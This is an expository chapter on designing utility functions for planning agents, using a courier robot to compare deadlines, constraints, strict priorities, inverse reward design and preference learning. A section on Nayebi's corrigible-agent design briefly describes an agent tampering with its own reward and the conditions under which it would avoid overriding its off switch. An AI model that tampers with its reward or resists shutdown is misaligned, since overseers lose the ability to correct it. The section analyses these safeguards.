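### Deadlines and conditions to maintain

For a goal with a deadline, Haddawy and Hanks give each point in time its own weight and multiply it by the value of what arrives then. In their example, a client wants as many tomatoes as possible at a warehouse that can receive up to 10 tons an hour. Any time from 8 a.m. to noon is equally good, and deliveries then lose value steadily until midnight. The client is also indifferent between delivering a constant amount at every point up to noon and delivering that amount at every point after noon. Numbering the hours from 0 at 8 a.m. to 16 at midnight, the weights are

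- 1/10 for each of the hours 0 to 4
- (17 − i)/156 for each hour i from 5 to 16

The five morning weights add up to 1/2. The afternoon numerators run from 12 down to 1 and add up to 78, and 78/156 is also 1/2. So the weights total 1, as they should.

The general definition requires the deadline to come after time 0, but the example puts it at time 0. "Deadline" here also means the earliest moment at which a delivery has value, whereas it ordinarily means the latest. Neither affects the weights. The client might still be surprised that the weight drops from 0.100 at noon to 0.077 at 1 p.m., which is more than three times as large as any later hourly drop. This drop follows from the client's two statements about the afternoon, and seeing it might lead the client to revise one of them.

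Another example, whose numbers are only illustrative, shows how simple arithmetic can reveal a problem in a utility function. The goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes, with nothing gained after 280 minutes. The weight for the i-th minute is (41 − i)/820, each ton counts for 10, and a full tank of fuel at the end adds 0.02. (There are 41 minute marks from 240 to 280 but only 40 weights, which add up to 1.) After the deadline, delivering two tons one minute sooner is worth 20/820, or about 0.024. That is more than the value of a full tank, so a planner with this function would burn all its fuel to save one minute.

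Adding utilities sometimes fails only because the designer chose an awkward factor. If the warehouse needs 100 tons and no more, the value of a delivery at 7 p.m. depends on how much has already arrived, which breaks additive independence. Haddawy and Hanks fix this by counting only the tons that don't take the total above 100, so the values of deliveries at different hours can be added again.

A maintenance goal is a condition that should hold throughout an interval, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 to 5. The model splits the day into stretches of constant temperature, scores each by its temperature and duration, and adds the scores. If the score is proportional to duration, twelve five-minute lapses count the same as one hour-long lapse. A designer who thinks the long lapse is worse, perhaps because the room contains vaccines, can make the penalty grow faster than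 the duration.

For the courier's single parcel, the deadline weights reduce to one curve giving the value of delivery at each arrival time. Engineers of real-time computer systems, such as radar trackers, call this a time-utility function and use it to schedule competing jobs to maximize the total value of the finished jobs. A hard deadline is a step from 1 to 0 at the deadline. Other curves can slope down gradually, or fall below zero if a late result does harm.

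The robot that left at 11:51 under a strict noon deadline took the stairs to avoid being one minute late. The next table compares a step at noon with a straight-line decline from full value at noon to zero at 12:30. Delivery is again worth up to 100, and the decline replaces the penalty of 0.5 a minute.

| Plan, leaving at 11:51 | Arrives | Step at noon | Slope from noon to 12:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
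| Stay parked | never | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 12:01 | −4 | 83 |
| Stairs | 11:56 | 69 | 69 |
| Careful | 12:51 | −18 | −18 |

The step suits a client whose van leaves at noon. If the client chose noon only because it is a round number, the slope fits better. The composite utility can represent either kind of deadline, but someone has to find out which kind the client has.

### Getting the weights from the client

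The weight of a factor depends on its range, so "damage matters twice as much as delivery" is not a usable answer. The courier's four plans take between 0 and 60 minutes and use between 0 and 9 units of energy. Over those ranges, the composite score can vary by 100 points for delivery, 200 for damage, 18 for energy and 30 for time, so time has about 9% of the total weight. If the robot had a plan that took 600 minutes, the weight of time would rise to 49%, even though the client still valued each minute the same.

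In the standard method, the designer measures the utility of specific outcomes using von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles between the best outcome (parcel delivered, robot undamaged) and the worst (parcel undelivered, robot damaged). The weight on delivery is the utility of delivering the parcel with damage to the robot, and the weight on avoiding damage is the utility of not delivering it but keeping the robot undamaged.

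The two answers also show whether a plain sum is adequate. If a client answers 1/3 and 2/3, the weights add up to 1, so a plain sum works, and their ratio matches that of the original 100 and 200 points. Answers of 0.5 and 0.75 add up to 1.25, which shows an interaction between a broken robot and a stranded parcel.

Similar questions give the curve for a single factor. The analyst asks the client which guaranteed delivery time would be as good as a coin toss between 0 and 60 minutes. If the client says 40 minutes, the last 20 minutes matter as much to them as the first 40, whereas an answer of 30 would suggest that every minute matters equally. The analyst then asks the same question about the ranges on either side of the answer, and keeps dividing them until there are enough points to draw a curve.

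This procedure assumes that people take probabilities at face value, and many experiments show that they don't. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that the curve depends systematically on the probability in the questions. If a client treats a stated 75% chance as if it were 65%, a designer who records 0.75 as the weight has recorded the wrong number. A later technique, the tradeoff method, largely avoids the problem for single-factor curves. The analyst keeps the probability fixed and finds an improvement in one branch of a gamble that just makes up for a set loss in the other branch. From the new starting point, the analyst then finds a further improvement that makes up for the same loss. The two improvements must be equally valuable, because any distortion of the probability affects both in the same way. The weights themselves still have to come from other questions. (Evidence from real systems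 shows that designers can set them badly even when the method is sound.)

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes a system with no utility function over optional goals, on the grounds that users' preferences are hard to elicit. The system analyzes which properties of a plan depend on which others, and leaves the choice to the user. This works while a person is there to choose, but a courier robot working alone needs the trade-offs specified in advance.

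### Choosing which goals to pursue

Weights become unavoidable when an agent has more goals than it can achieve. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* describes this as normal at NASA, where the Hubble telescope receives far more observation requests than it can fulfill and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more sites than its time and energy allow. A goal indicator for "visit every site" would give every feasible plan a score of 0.

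In net-benefit planning, the utility of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of achieving them. Suppose a rover could visit three rocks, and the mission team values each unit of energy at one point.

| Rocks visited | Value | Energy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| A and B | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 | −10 |
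| A and C | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| B and C | 85 | 82 | 3 |
| All three | 115 | 85 | 30 |

The rover should visit both A and B. It can't reach this answer by judging each rock separately, because B is close to A and takes only 5 more units to reach from there. Visiting both rocks gives the sum of their values but uses fewer units than two separate trips.

*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) distinguishes this from oversubscription planning, in which the rover collects as much value as it can within a fixed budget. With a budget of 75 units of energy, the rover would drive to C alone for 60 points instead of to A and B for 55, using 55 more units to gain 5 more points. That makes sense if unused energy is worthless, but not if the rover could save it for tomorrow. Hard limits like this have defenders, as do designs that rank one factor strictly above another.

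Net-benefit planning doesn't need special software. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) turns each optional goal into a compulsory one. The planner can satisfy it either by achieving the original goal at no extra cost or by skipping that goal and taking a penalty equal to its value. The lowest-cost plan for the new problem is then the plan with the highest net benefit for the old one. On problems from an international planning competition, ordinary cost-minimizing planners did better on the converted versions than specialized net-benefit planners did on the originals.

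### A composite utility as an uncertain pass mark

Bordley and LiCalzi's theorem on uncertain targets connects the goal indicator and the composite, because it applies to any bounded composite utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, had already proved a version for gambles with known probabilities.

The proof rests on a coincidence of shape. Rescale a bounded utility function so that it runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 in this way is also a cumulative probability distribution, which gives the chance that some random quantity T is no higher than a given level. So U(x) can be read as the probability that outcome x is at least as good as a random target T. Averaging over everything that might happen under a plan gives

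EU(plan) = P(the outcome is at least as good as T)

provided that T is independent of the plan.

On the courier's original composite, the worst possible run scores −248: the robot fails to deliver, damage occurs, and the run uses 9 units of energy and 60 minutes. An instant delivery with no damage or energy use would score 100. Suppose a pass mark is drawn at random, with every value between −248 and 100 equally likely. The corridor has a 94.5% chance of meeting it, the stairs 90.4%, the careful plan 85.1% and staying parked 71.3%. This is the same ranking as before, so a robot that maximizes the composite also maximizes its chance of reaching a goal, which here is to meet the pass mark. The goal indicator is the case in which the designer knows exactly where the line between success and failure falls.

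The designer still needs exchange rates between the four factors, because the target is on a scale that already combines them. The equivalence does explain attitudes to risk. If low targets are more likely than high ones, the first improvements above the worst outcome add the most to the chance of success, so the agent is cautious. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this distribution of targets a pessimistic benchmark.

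The meaning of the random target is less clear when the client has no actual deadline or threshold in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three readings: what the client would get by walking away from the decision, a minimum acceptable level that the client knows only roughly, or the results that someone in the client's position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these seems completely convincing.

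The theorem also has two limits. First, if the penalty for time grows without bound, there is no worst outcome, so the designer must cap the penalty before rescaling. Second, the target must not depend on the plan. A client who sees the robot head for the stairs may start to expect the parcel in five minutes, and so judge a ten-minute delivery more harshly than if the robot had taken the corridor. A function of the outcome can't represent this unless the outcome includes what the client expected. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats such cases as a wider family of choice rules, with expected utility as the special case in which plan and target are independent.

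When there are several factors, Bordley and LiCalzi propose setting a target for each and combining the targets in a tree, like the fault trees engineers use to calculate how likely a machine is to fail. A house might be acceptable if its price is reasonable, or if both its location and its facilities are good enough. The probability that the house is acceptable then follows from the probabilities of meeting the separate targets. For the courier, a run might be acceptable if the parcel arrives in time and the robot either is undamaged or can be repaired the same day. A tree like this can represent interactions that a plain sum misses. It has no weights, but the designer must still supply a probability for every uncertain target.

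## The case for limits and priorities instead of a single sum

The courier's composite utility allows any factor to be traded for another. It subtracts 200 points for damage and half a point for each minute, so the robot would accept guaranteed damage to save more than 400 minutes. Some clients would refuse to trade damage for time, whatever the weights. They want the robot to keep damage below a limit or to put safety ahead of everything else, and they see no sense in converting damage into minutes. A designer can take a factor out of the sum by setting a limit on it, by ranking the factors strictly, or by reporting each factor separately and letting a person choose.

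### Three devices, tried on the courier

A constraint is a limit that a plan must meet before its score counts. Suppose the courier has to maximize its chance of delivery while keeping the chance of damage to at most 0.01 and the time to at most 30 minutes. The stairs break the first limit and the careful plan breaks the second. That leaves staying parked and the corridor, and the robot takes the corridor because it offers a better chance of delivery.

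With limits, the client never has to name an exchange rate. In *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, Malerba and Mannion suggest that a user may find it easier to set a threshold of zero for car crashes than to give a crash a weight of −1.5. But a limit can be too strict. If the client cuts the time allowed to 9 minutes, the only plan left is to stay parked. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe a mining company that could rule out breaching its supply contracts, although its managers might accept a breach if the payoff were high enough.

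With strict priority, the robot compares plans on the most important factor and looks at the next factor only to break a tie. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries order words. If delivery comes first, the courier picks the careful plan because its 0.96 chance of delivery is the highest. If damage comes first, three plans tie at zero damage, and the courier again picks the careful plan because it has the best chance of delivery among them.

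The third device is to keep the scores apart. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate score for each factor, and a plan drops out only if some other plan is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. None of the courier's four plans drops out, so the user sees all four and picks one.

For the mining company, Vamplew and colleagues propose learning a set of policies, one for each guess at how much a breach would damage the company's reputation. The managers then compare how the policies behave and choose one. A single neural network can learn the whole set by taking the guess as an extra input, so experience gathered under one guess also improves the policies for the others. If the managers change their minds, they can switch policies without retraining.

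Someone still has to choose, and choosing the corridor over the stairs still implies a weight of at least 55 points on damage if the other weights are unchanged. But a user who is present can judge visible behavior instead of abstract weights.

### When the goal may be out of reach

The question of priorities came up in planning research because of dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. A courier lying at the bottom of the stairs with a broken wheel is in one. The usual objective in planning is to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. In a dead end the total grows forever, so any plan with a chance of reaching one has an infinite expected cost. Even the courier's careful plan fails 4% of the time, and if those failures are dead ends, all of its plans have infinite expected cost and the planner can't rank them. Averaging over only the successful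 runs is no better, because a plan that nearly always failed would score well if its rare successes were quick.

One fix is to let the agent quit at any point for a fixed penalty. The next table applies this to the courier, using the composite's weights for damage, energy and time. The robot incurs the penalty whenever it fails to deliver.

| Penalty for quitting | Stay parked | Corridor | Stairs | Careful | Cheapest plan |
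|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 19 | 33.5 | 52 | Corridor |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 109 | 78.5 | 88 | Stairs |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 209 | 128.5 | 128 | Careful |

Each figure in the first row is 100 minus the plan's composite total. Setting a penalty for quitting is therefore the same as setting a value for a delivery, so the designer still has to choose a weight.

Freire and Delgado prove that for any two plans with different chances of success, a large enough penalty makes the more reliable plan score higher, but that no single penalty does so in every problem. With a penalty of 2,000, the careful plan scores half a point higher. If it took two minutes longer, the robot would choose the stairs again. Freire and Delgado prove the same two results for discounting, which gives less weight to later costs.

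Their own criterion, the fixed bonus for success plus a bounded utility for cost, is called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics):

U = u(C) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

Here C is the total cost, and u falls as C rises. Unlike a penalty for quitting, a single K that exceeds the range of u ranks every success above every failure in all problems. The size of K also limits how much reliability the agent will give up to save cost. A plan with chance of success P′ can beat a more reliable plan with chance P only if

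P′ / P > K / (K + range of u)

Suppose the range is 1, and one plan succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 while another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If K is above 89, the agent picks the first plan regardless of the costs. If K is smaller, it could pick the second.

Freire and Delgado use u(C) = e^(−0.1C) in their experiments. If the courier uses the same form, with C as the composite's charge for energy and time, then C is 9 for the corridor and 48 for the careful plan. With the stairs closed and K = 2, the corridor scores 2.21 and the careful plan 1.93. The robot still ranks every delivery above every failure, but it doesn't spend 50 minutes to raise the chance of delivery by six percentage points. The careful plan scores higher once K passes about 6.6, and from K = 15 upwards no difference in C could make the robot choose the corridor.

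The result changes if the robot can also take the stairs. If damage counts as a further cost of 200, the stairs score 2.28 with K = 2, and the robot takes them. Because u is bounded, a breakage can lower the score only so much, and a delivery by a robot that breaks ranks above a failed delivery by one that stays intact. GUBS gives priority only to the goal, so a client who worries about damage still needs a separate limit on it.

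### The objection to Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. A familiar objection is that every action carries some tiny chance of harm, and two actions almost never carry exactly the same chance. A robot that took the ranking literally would therefore decide almost everything by the first law and rarely use the other two.

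The courier has the same problem if damage ranks above delivery. The ranking worked earlier only because the table gives three of the plans exactly zero chance of damage. If the corridor's chance were one in a million and the careful plan's were one in two million, the robot would stay parked forever. If staying parked had its own risk, perhaps because people trip over the robot, the robot would look for the safest corner of the building, and the parcel would still not affect its choice. Ranking delivery first makes energy and time irrelevant in the same way, except in an exact tie.

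Strict priority breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition. If damage ranks strictly above delivery, no gamble between a clean delivery and a damaged robot is exactly as good as failing to deliver with nothing broken, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of damage makes the gamble worse. Such an agent is still coherent. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one. But the ranking leaves the agent unable to do anything useful.

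Defenders of priorities reply with thresholds. If the courier robot treats any chance of damage up to 0.01 as good enough, and only then compares plans by their chance of delivery, it leaves its dock again and takes the careful plan. If it also treats any chance of delivery of at least 0.90 as good enough, it compares the plans that meet both thresholds by time and takes the corridor, which is faster.

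This threshold lets the lower rules influence the robot's choices, but it has drawbacks. The robot ignores any chance of damage below the threshold, so it would raise that chance from 0 to 0.0099 for the smallest gain in delivery, yet no gain would make it accept 0.0101. Limiting the risk on each run also doesn't limit the risk over many runs. If every run has a 0.01 chance of damage, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of damage at least once, so a designer who cares about the robot's whole working life has to set a total allowance and divide it among the runs.

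The cut-off also has to be fixed. If any two plans with damage chances within 0.01 of each other counted as tied on damage, the preferences could form a cycle. Suppose three plans have damage chances of 0, 0.008 and 0.016 and delivery chances of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. The second beats the first on delivery, and the third beats the second on delivery, but the first beats the third on damage.

### Whether one number is enough

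Reinforcement learning researchers have debated the same question more generally. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can all arise from maximizing a single reward. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and discovered new openings and surprising shapes. The paper also remarks in passing that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

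Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object mainly to that remark. They point out that a strict ranking of priorities can't be represented as a single number, and that no weighted sum can reach some reasonable compromises. An agent that has learned about each factor separately can adapt almost at once when the client's priorities change, but one that has only ever seen a total can't. They add that animals don't have a single drive either, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

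The courier example shows how a weighted sum can miss a compromise. Suppose the stairs are closed and a middle route offers a 0.92 chance of delivery in 40 minutes. The corridor is less reliable than this route and the careful plan is slower, so neither is better on both counts. If a delivery is worth 100 points and each minute subtracts w points, the middle route beats the corridor only if w is below 0.067 and beats the careful plan only if w is above 0.2. No value of w therefore selects the middle route, although a client who needs the parcel within 45 minutes would want it.

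That client can still use a single number. A function that gives no credit for deliveries after 45 minutes scores the middle route at 92, the corridor at 90 and the careful plan at 0. The example is evidence against linear weights, but a composite score can be nonlinear.

Limits on probabilities are a harder case. A utility function can penalize a run for taking more than 30 minutes, because the duration is part of the outcome. The chance of damage is a property of the plan, and capping it breaks independence. Under a damage limit of 0.01, the client prefers the corridor to the stairs because the stairs exceed the limit. Now suppose the robot stays parked on nine days out of ten and uses one of the two routes on the tenth. On any given day, the stairs then give a 0.095 chance of delivery, against 0.09 for the corridor, and their chance of damage is exactly 0.01. Both options are within the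 limit, so the client now prefers the stairs, even though the only change was to add the same nine idle days to each option. Bowling and colleagues construct an abstract example of the same kind, and another in which a constraint breaks continuity.

Because of this reversal, a robot allowed to choose its route at random can take the stairs on one run in ten and the corridor on the rest. This raises the chance of delivery from 0.900 to 0.905 but uses up the whole damage allowance. A client who set the limit because breakages are unacceptable would be unlikely to consider this an improvement.

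Some instructions can't be expressed by a reward based only on the latest step, even though they involve no trade-off. With "come back by a different route from the one you took out", as with the scratched wall, the reward depends on what the robot did earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a reward based only on the latest step can express a given task, and construct one if it can.

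One number is enough for any client whose preferences meet the conditions. Vamplew and colleagues are right that strict rankings don't meet them, but the objection to Asimov's laws makes it doubtful that many clients literally have strict rankings. The argument Vamplew and colleagues make about changing priorities is stronger, because it holds even for a client whose preferences meet every condition but who may want something different next month.

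### Limits on walking robots

The best practical evidence for constraints comes from legged robots. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, report that engineers who train walking controllers often write ten or more reward terms and often spend several months tuning the weights. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), for example, describes a four-legged robot trained on a sum of 14 terms, with weights from 0.00002 for the force on the feet to 10 for the gait.

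Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms (following the commanded speed, low torque and smooth action) and turned the rest into 11 constraints. An engineer who wants the feet to rise 10 centimeters enters that number, and joint limits can come directly from the robot's specification file. They trained controllers in simulation for seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms, six with four legs and one with two. They retuned only the weight on torque between robots, and every controller stayed within its limits. They also ran controllers on two of the real robots. However, the training algorithm's own settings can affect whether a controller meets its limits. With two of the alternatives they tried, unwanted body movement came to 0.44 and 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

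Training algorithms often enforce a limit by means of a price. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, use the standard method, which maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as training goes on. While the cost is over the limit λ rises, and when there is room to spare it falls, though never below zero. For a courier that scores 100 for delivery and nothing else, the stairs score 95 − 0.1λ and the corridor 90, so λ has to pass 50 before the robot gives up the stairs. The designer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the weight. *CaT* (2024) uses a different mechanism on a four-legged robot called Solo: each violation during training brings a chance of losing all future reward.

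Huang and colleagues used their method to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot walked on about a sixth of the energy it used with a conventional predictive controller, and 2.3 times less than with a controller trained with energy as one weighted penalty among others. They still had to search for a good energy limit step by step, but the limit is a physical quantity, and they could tell from each trial how far to move it.

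In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) explain why weights tuned on one terrain often fail on another. On harder ground, the terms for following commands grow until they far outweigh the fixed penalties for jerky motion. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, their constrained controller changed its upper-body commands 2.50 times more gently than one trained with smoothness penalties, and upper-body acceleration was 2.18 times lower. The same limits worked on every terrain they tried.

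Their simulation results suggest that constraints as such deserve only part of the credit.

| Average joint acceleration on flat ground | Upper body | Lower body |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted smoothness penalties | 7.32 | 16.82 |
| Constraints by the CaT method | 7.19 | 25.80 |

The older constraint method did no better than the penalties on the upper body and clearly worse on the legs. The new controller lowered the upper-body figure to 3.80. It includes a penalty that starts at 70% of each limit, but removing this penalty raised the figure only to 4.00, so most of the gain probably came from setting separate limits for the arms (20 radians per second squared) and the legs (600). Panchal and colleagues warn that limits which work on four-legged robots often make a humanoid too cautious or stop it from learning.

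A limit on the finished controller doesn't protect the robot while it is learning. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) found that ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning both kept breaking their limits during training. Its solution returns to weights, but the algorithm shrinks the reward relative to the penalty as the robot approaches a limit. A real four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch this way within an hour, without falling.

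These experiments are good evidence that engineers find limits easier to set than weights, but weaker evidence that some factors should never be traded off against others. Several of these systems enforce their limits through penalties or multipliers, and the walking controllers of Kim and Panchal still combine the remaining terms in an ordinary weighted sum.

### Ranked utilities for agents that accept correction

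A designer can imitate a strict ranking inside a sum by making the gaps between the weights large enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching. Answers score from 0 to 1, and a bonus for finding useful documents adds at most 0.25, so a fully right answer always outranks a wholly wrong one. But the ranking can fail when strategies are compared by expected score. A strategy that is right 80% of the time and always earns the full bonus has an expected score of 1.05, while one that is right 90% of the time and never earns the bonus has an expected score of 0.9.

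Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weight gaps for a more ambitious purpose. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five utilities in order of importance: waiting for human approval before acting, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and finally doing the task. The total is

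U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0

The task utility must stay between −B and B, and the weights must also satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅, where c is the smallest irreversible change that counts, on a scale from 0 to 1

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. Nayebi considers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, and proves that an agent that maximizes this total always waits, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those bounds.

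The objection to Asimov's laws doesn't apply to the first term, because the agent chooses whether to wait for approval, so the term doesn't depend on small probabilities. The fourth term is more vulnerable to the objection, since nearly everything an agent does changes something permanently. For this term, c acts as a threshold, and a strict threshold requires a large weight. With c = 0.01, the fourth weight has to exceed 200.

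Nayebi motivates the design with a proof that no single reward can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its own reward to get more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophes receive a positive score. The proof doesn't show that using a single number is the problem, because the five-part total is also a single number. It differs from an ordinary task reward in what it counts.

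A second theorem allows for error in the agent's utilities and planning. In one round, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the combined error. For the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so a combined error of 0.01 allows at most a 3.2% chance of failure. Larger gaps make the constant smaller, but they also magnify any mistake in the terms with large weights, because the error is measured on the weighted total.

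The guarantee for many rounds can hold only if the discount factor γ, the value of a reward one round ahead relative to the same reward now, is below 1/9. It requires the safety margins to exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ). One of those margins is always smaller than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always larger than 4α₄ because the first three weights all exceed the fourth, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. An agent that discounts future rewards this heavily could hardly plan a trip down the corridor. Enlarging the gaps as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, can't satisfy the condition, because the large weights raise the requirement along with the margins.

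## The case for inferring the function instead of writing it

Defenders of inference think the courier robot has so far been wrong to take its written function literally, whether that function is a goal indicator, a composite or a set of limits. The designer tests the function in a few buildings, so it is good evidence only of what the designer wants there. On this view, the robot should treat the written function as a clue to the true one and combine it with other clues, such as a client's choices between recorded runs.

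### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives this idea a mathematical form. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on a map of dirt and grass, and doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that takes her function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on her lava-free map, so her choice of function is not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

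The robot therefore considers many candidates for the true function. For each one, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to write what she wrote:

P(written function | true function, known environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true score of the behavior the written function produces there)

The number β is the robot's assumption about how good Alice is at designing functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to convert these likelihoods into a probability for each candidate.

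Suppose the courier's designer could have written three functions, one leading to the corridor, one to the stairs and one to the careful plan, and chose the first. The two candidates for the true function are the original composite, with its penalty of 200 for damage, and the same composite with a penalty of 20, under which the stairs would score 84.5 and the corridor still 81. With β = 0.1, the designer would have chosen the corridor function with probability 0.79 under the first candidate and 0.41 under the second. If the robot began by considering the candidates equally likely, it would then give the 200-point penalty a probability of 0.66. With β = 1, which assumes a much more careful designer, this rises to 0.97.

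Suppose the robot now works in a building with marble floors, which the designer never tested. A shortcut over the marble scores 81 on everything the designer considered, and a carpeted detour scores 70. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing marble being worth −50, 0 or +50 points. Averaged over these three values, the shortcut still scores 81, so the robot takes it. Maximizing the average is the same as using one function with average weights, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot pick the plan with the best worst case. The shortcut could score as little as 31, compared with 70 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

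Adding a constant to a utility function normally changes nothing, but when an agent plans for the worst case, the constant can change which candidate function looks worst. The designer of the method therefore has to pick a reference point that all the candidates score equally. In a preliminary comparison, the average behavior on the training map worked best.

The experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing, and counted how often the robot entered lava. The robot that inferred the intended function entered it less often than the robot that took the written function literally, even with only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both did much worse when Alice's function scored the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target. No human designers took part, so the experiments tested the inference but not the assumption about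 how people write functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise several objections themselves, including that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. If marble were worth +50, the courier would give up a plan worth 131 for one worth 70. They reply that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer, and here one question would be enough to learn marble's value.

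A harder objection to answer is that the true function may not be among the candidates. If the robot describes terrain by its color values and considers only weighted sums of them, probably no candidate penalizes lava and treats everything else correctly. The robot could then become confident in a wrong function. The formula also assumes that designers make independent, random errors, whereas real designers may all forget the same thing. A better model of error would help, but somebody would have to choose that model too.

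### Designing for one environment at a time

Tuning one function for many environments is frustrating, because a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one building can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate function for each environment. The functions may contradict one another. The robot treats each as evidence about a single true function and multiplies the likelihoods:

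P(true | all written functions) ∝ P(true) × P(written₁ | true, environment₁) × … × P(writtenₙ | true, environmentₙ)

The courier's designer could weigh damage against time in a building with stairs, then politeness against time in a crowded building without stairs, instead of setting all the weights at once.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person, and participants set four weights with sliders. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it easier. In new environments it led to 69.8% less regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible true score. Treating the single jointly designed function as evidence also improved its results, but separate design still did better.

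In further experiments on the grid maps, the method had the clearest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and little or none when every map contained all five. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. The participants had an easier task than a real designer, because the researchers showed them the desired path and asked for a function that would produce it. The studies are good evidence that people can tune weights faster this way, but they don't test whether people can work out what they want.

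The robot can also help choose the environments. In the courier's building, the corridor is best whether the penalty for damage is 150 or 300 points, so the designer's behavior there can't distinguish the two. Suppose another building has a safe route that scores 20 points less than the stairs before damage, and the stairs again have a one-in-ten chance of damage. The stairs are better if the penalty is 150 points and the safe route is better if it is 300, so the designer's answer for that building would help distinguish them.

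In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) automate this search. Their program samples possible environments, estimates how much the designer's answer to each would reduce its uncertainty, and proposes the most informative one. They tested it on simulated driving with 14 robotics experts from their institution. The resulting functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than functions designed on random environments or on the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road on which the car crashed. Others led to near misses that broke none of the seven rules the researchers used for checking.

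The method also partly addresses the objection about missing candidates. When a new environment exposes a factor nobody had included, the designer can add it, and the program recalculates everything from the earlier answers. But the program can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan acknowledge that a robot could still fail in unexpected ways if the real world is very different from the simulator.

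### Learning from comparisons

Many clients couldn't write even one function, but could watch two runs and choose the better one. Ratner and colleagues point out that a supervisor may recognize good behavior without being able to demonstrate it. They cite work from 2017 by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who drew pairs from an agent's own experience and asked people to compare them. A common model of the answers is

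P(client picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

The learning algorithm adjusts U to make the client's choices as likely as possible. On the courier's composite, a successful corridor run scores 91 and a successful careful run scores 52. With β = 0.1, a client with that utility function would pick the corridor run over the careful run 98% of the time. An undamaged delivery by the stairs scores 91.5, and the client would pick it over the corridor run only 51% of the time.

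In this model, inconsistent answers are therefore a sign that two runs are almost equally good. If the answers were inconsistent because the client was tired or couldn't see the scratch on the wall in the video, the robot learns the wrong utilities. Perfectly consistent answers are a problem too, because they give only the order of the runs. A client who always ranks a clean delivery first, a harmless failure second and a damaged robot last hasn't shown what risk of damage is worth taking. The designer can also ask about gambles or assume that the function is a weighted sum, but either way has to make an assumption about how people choose.

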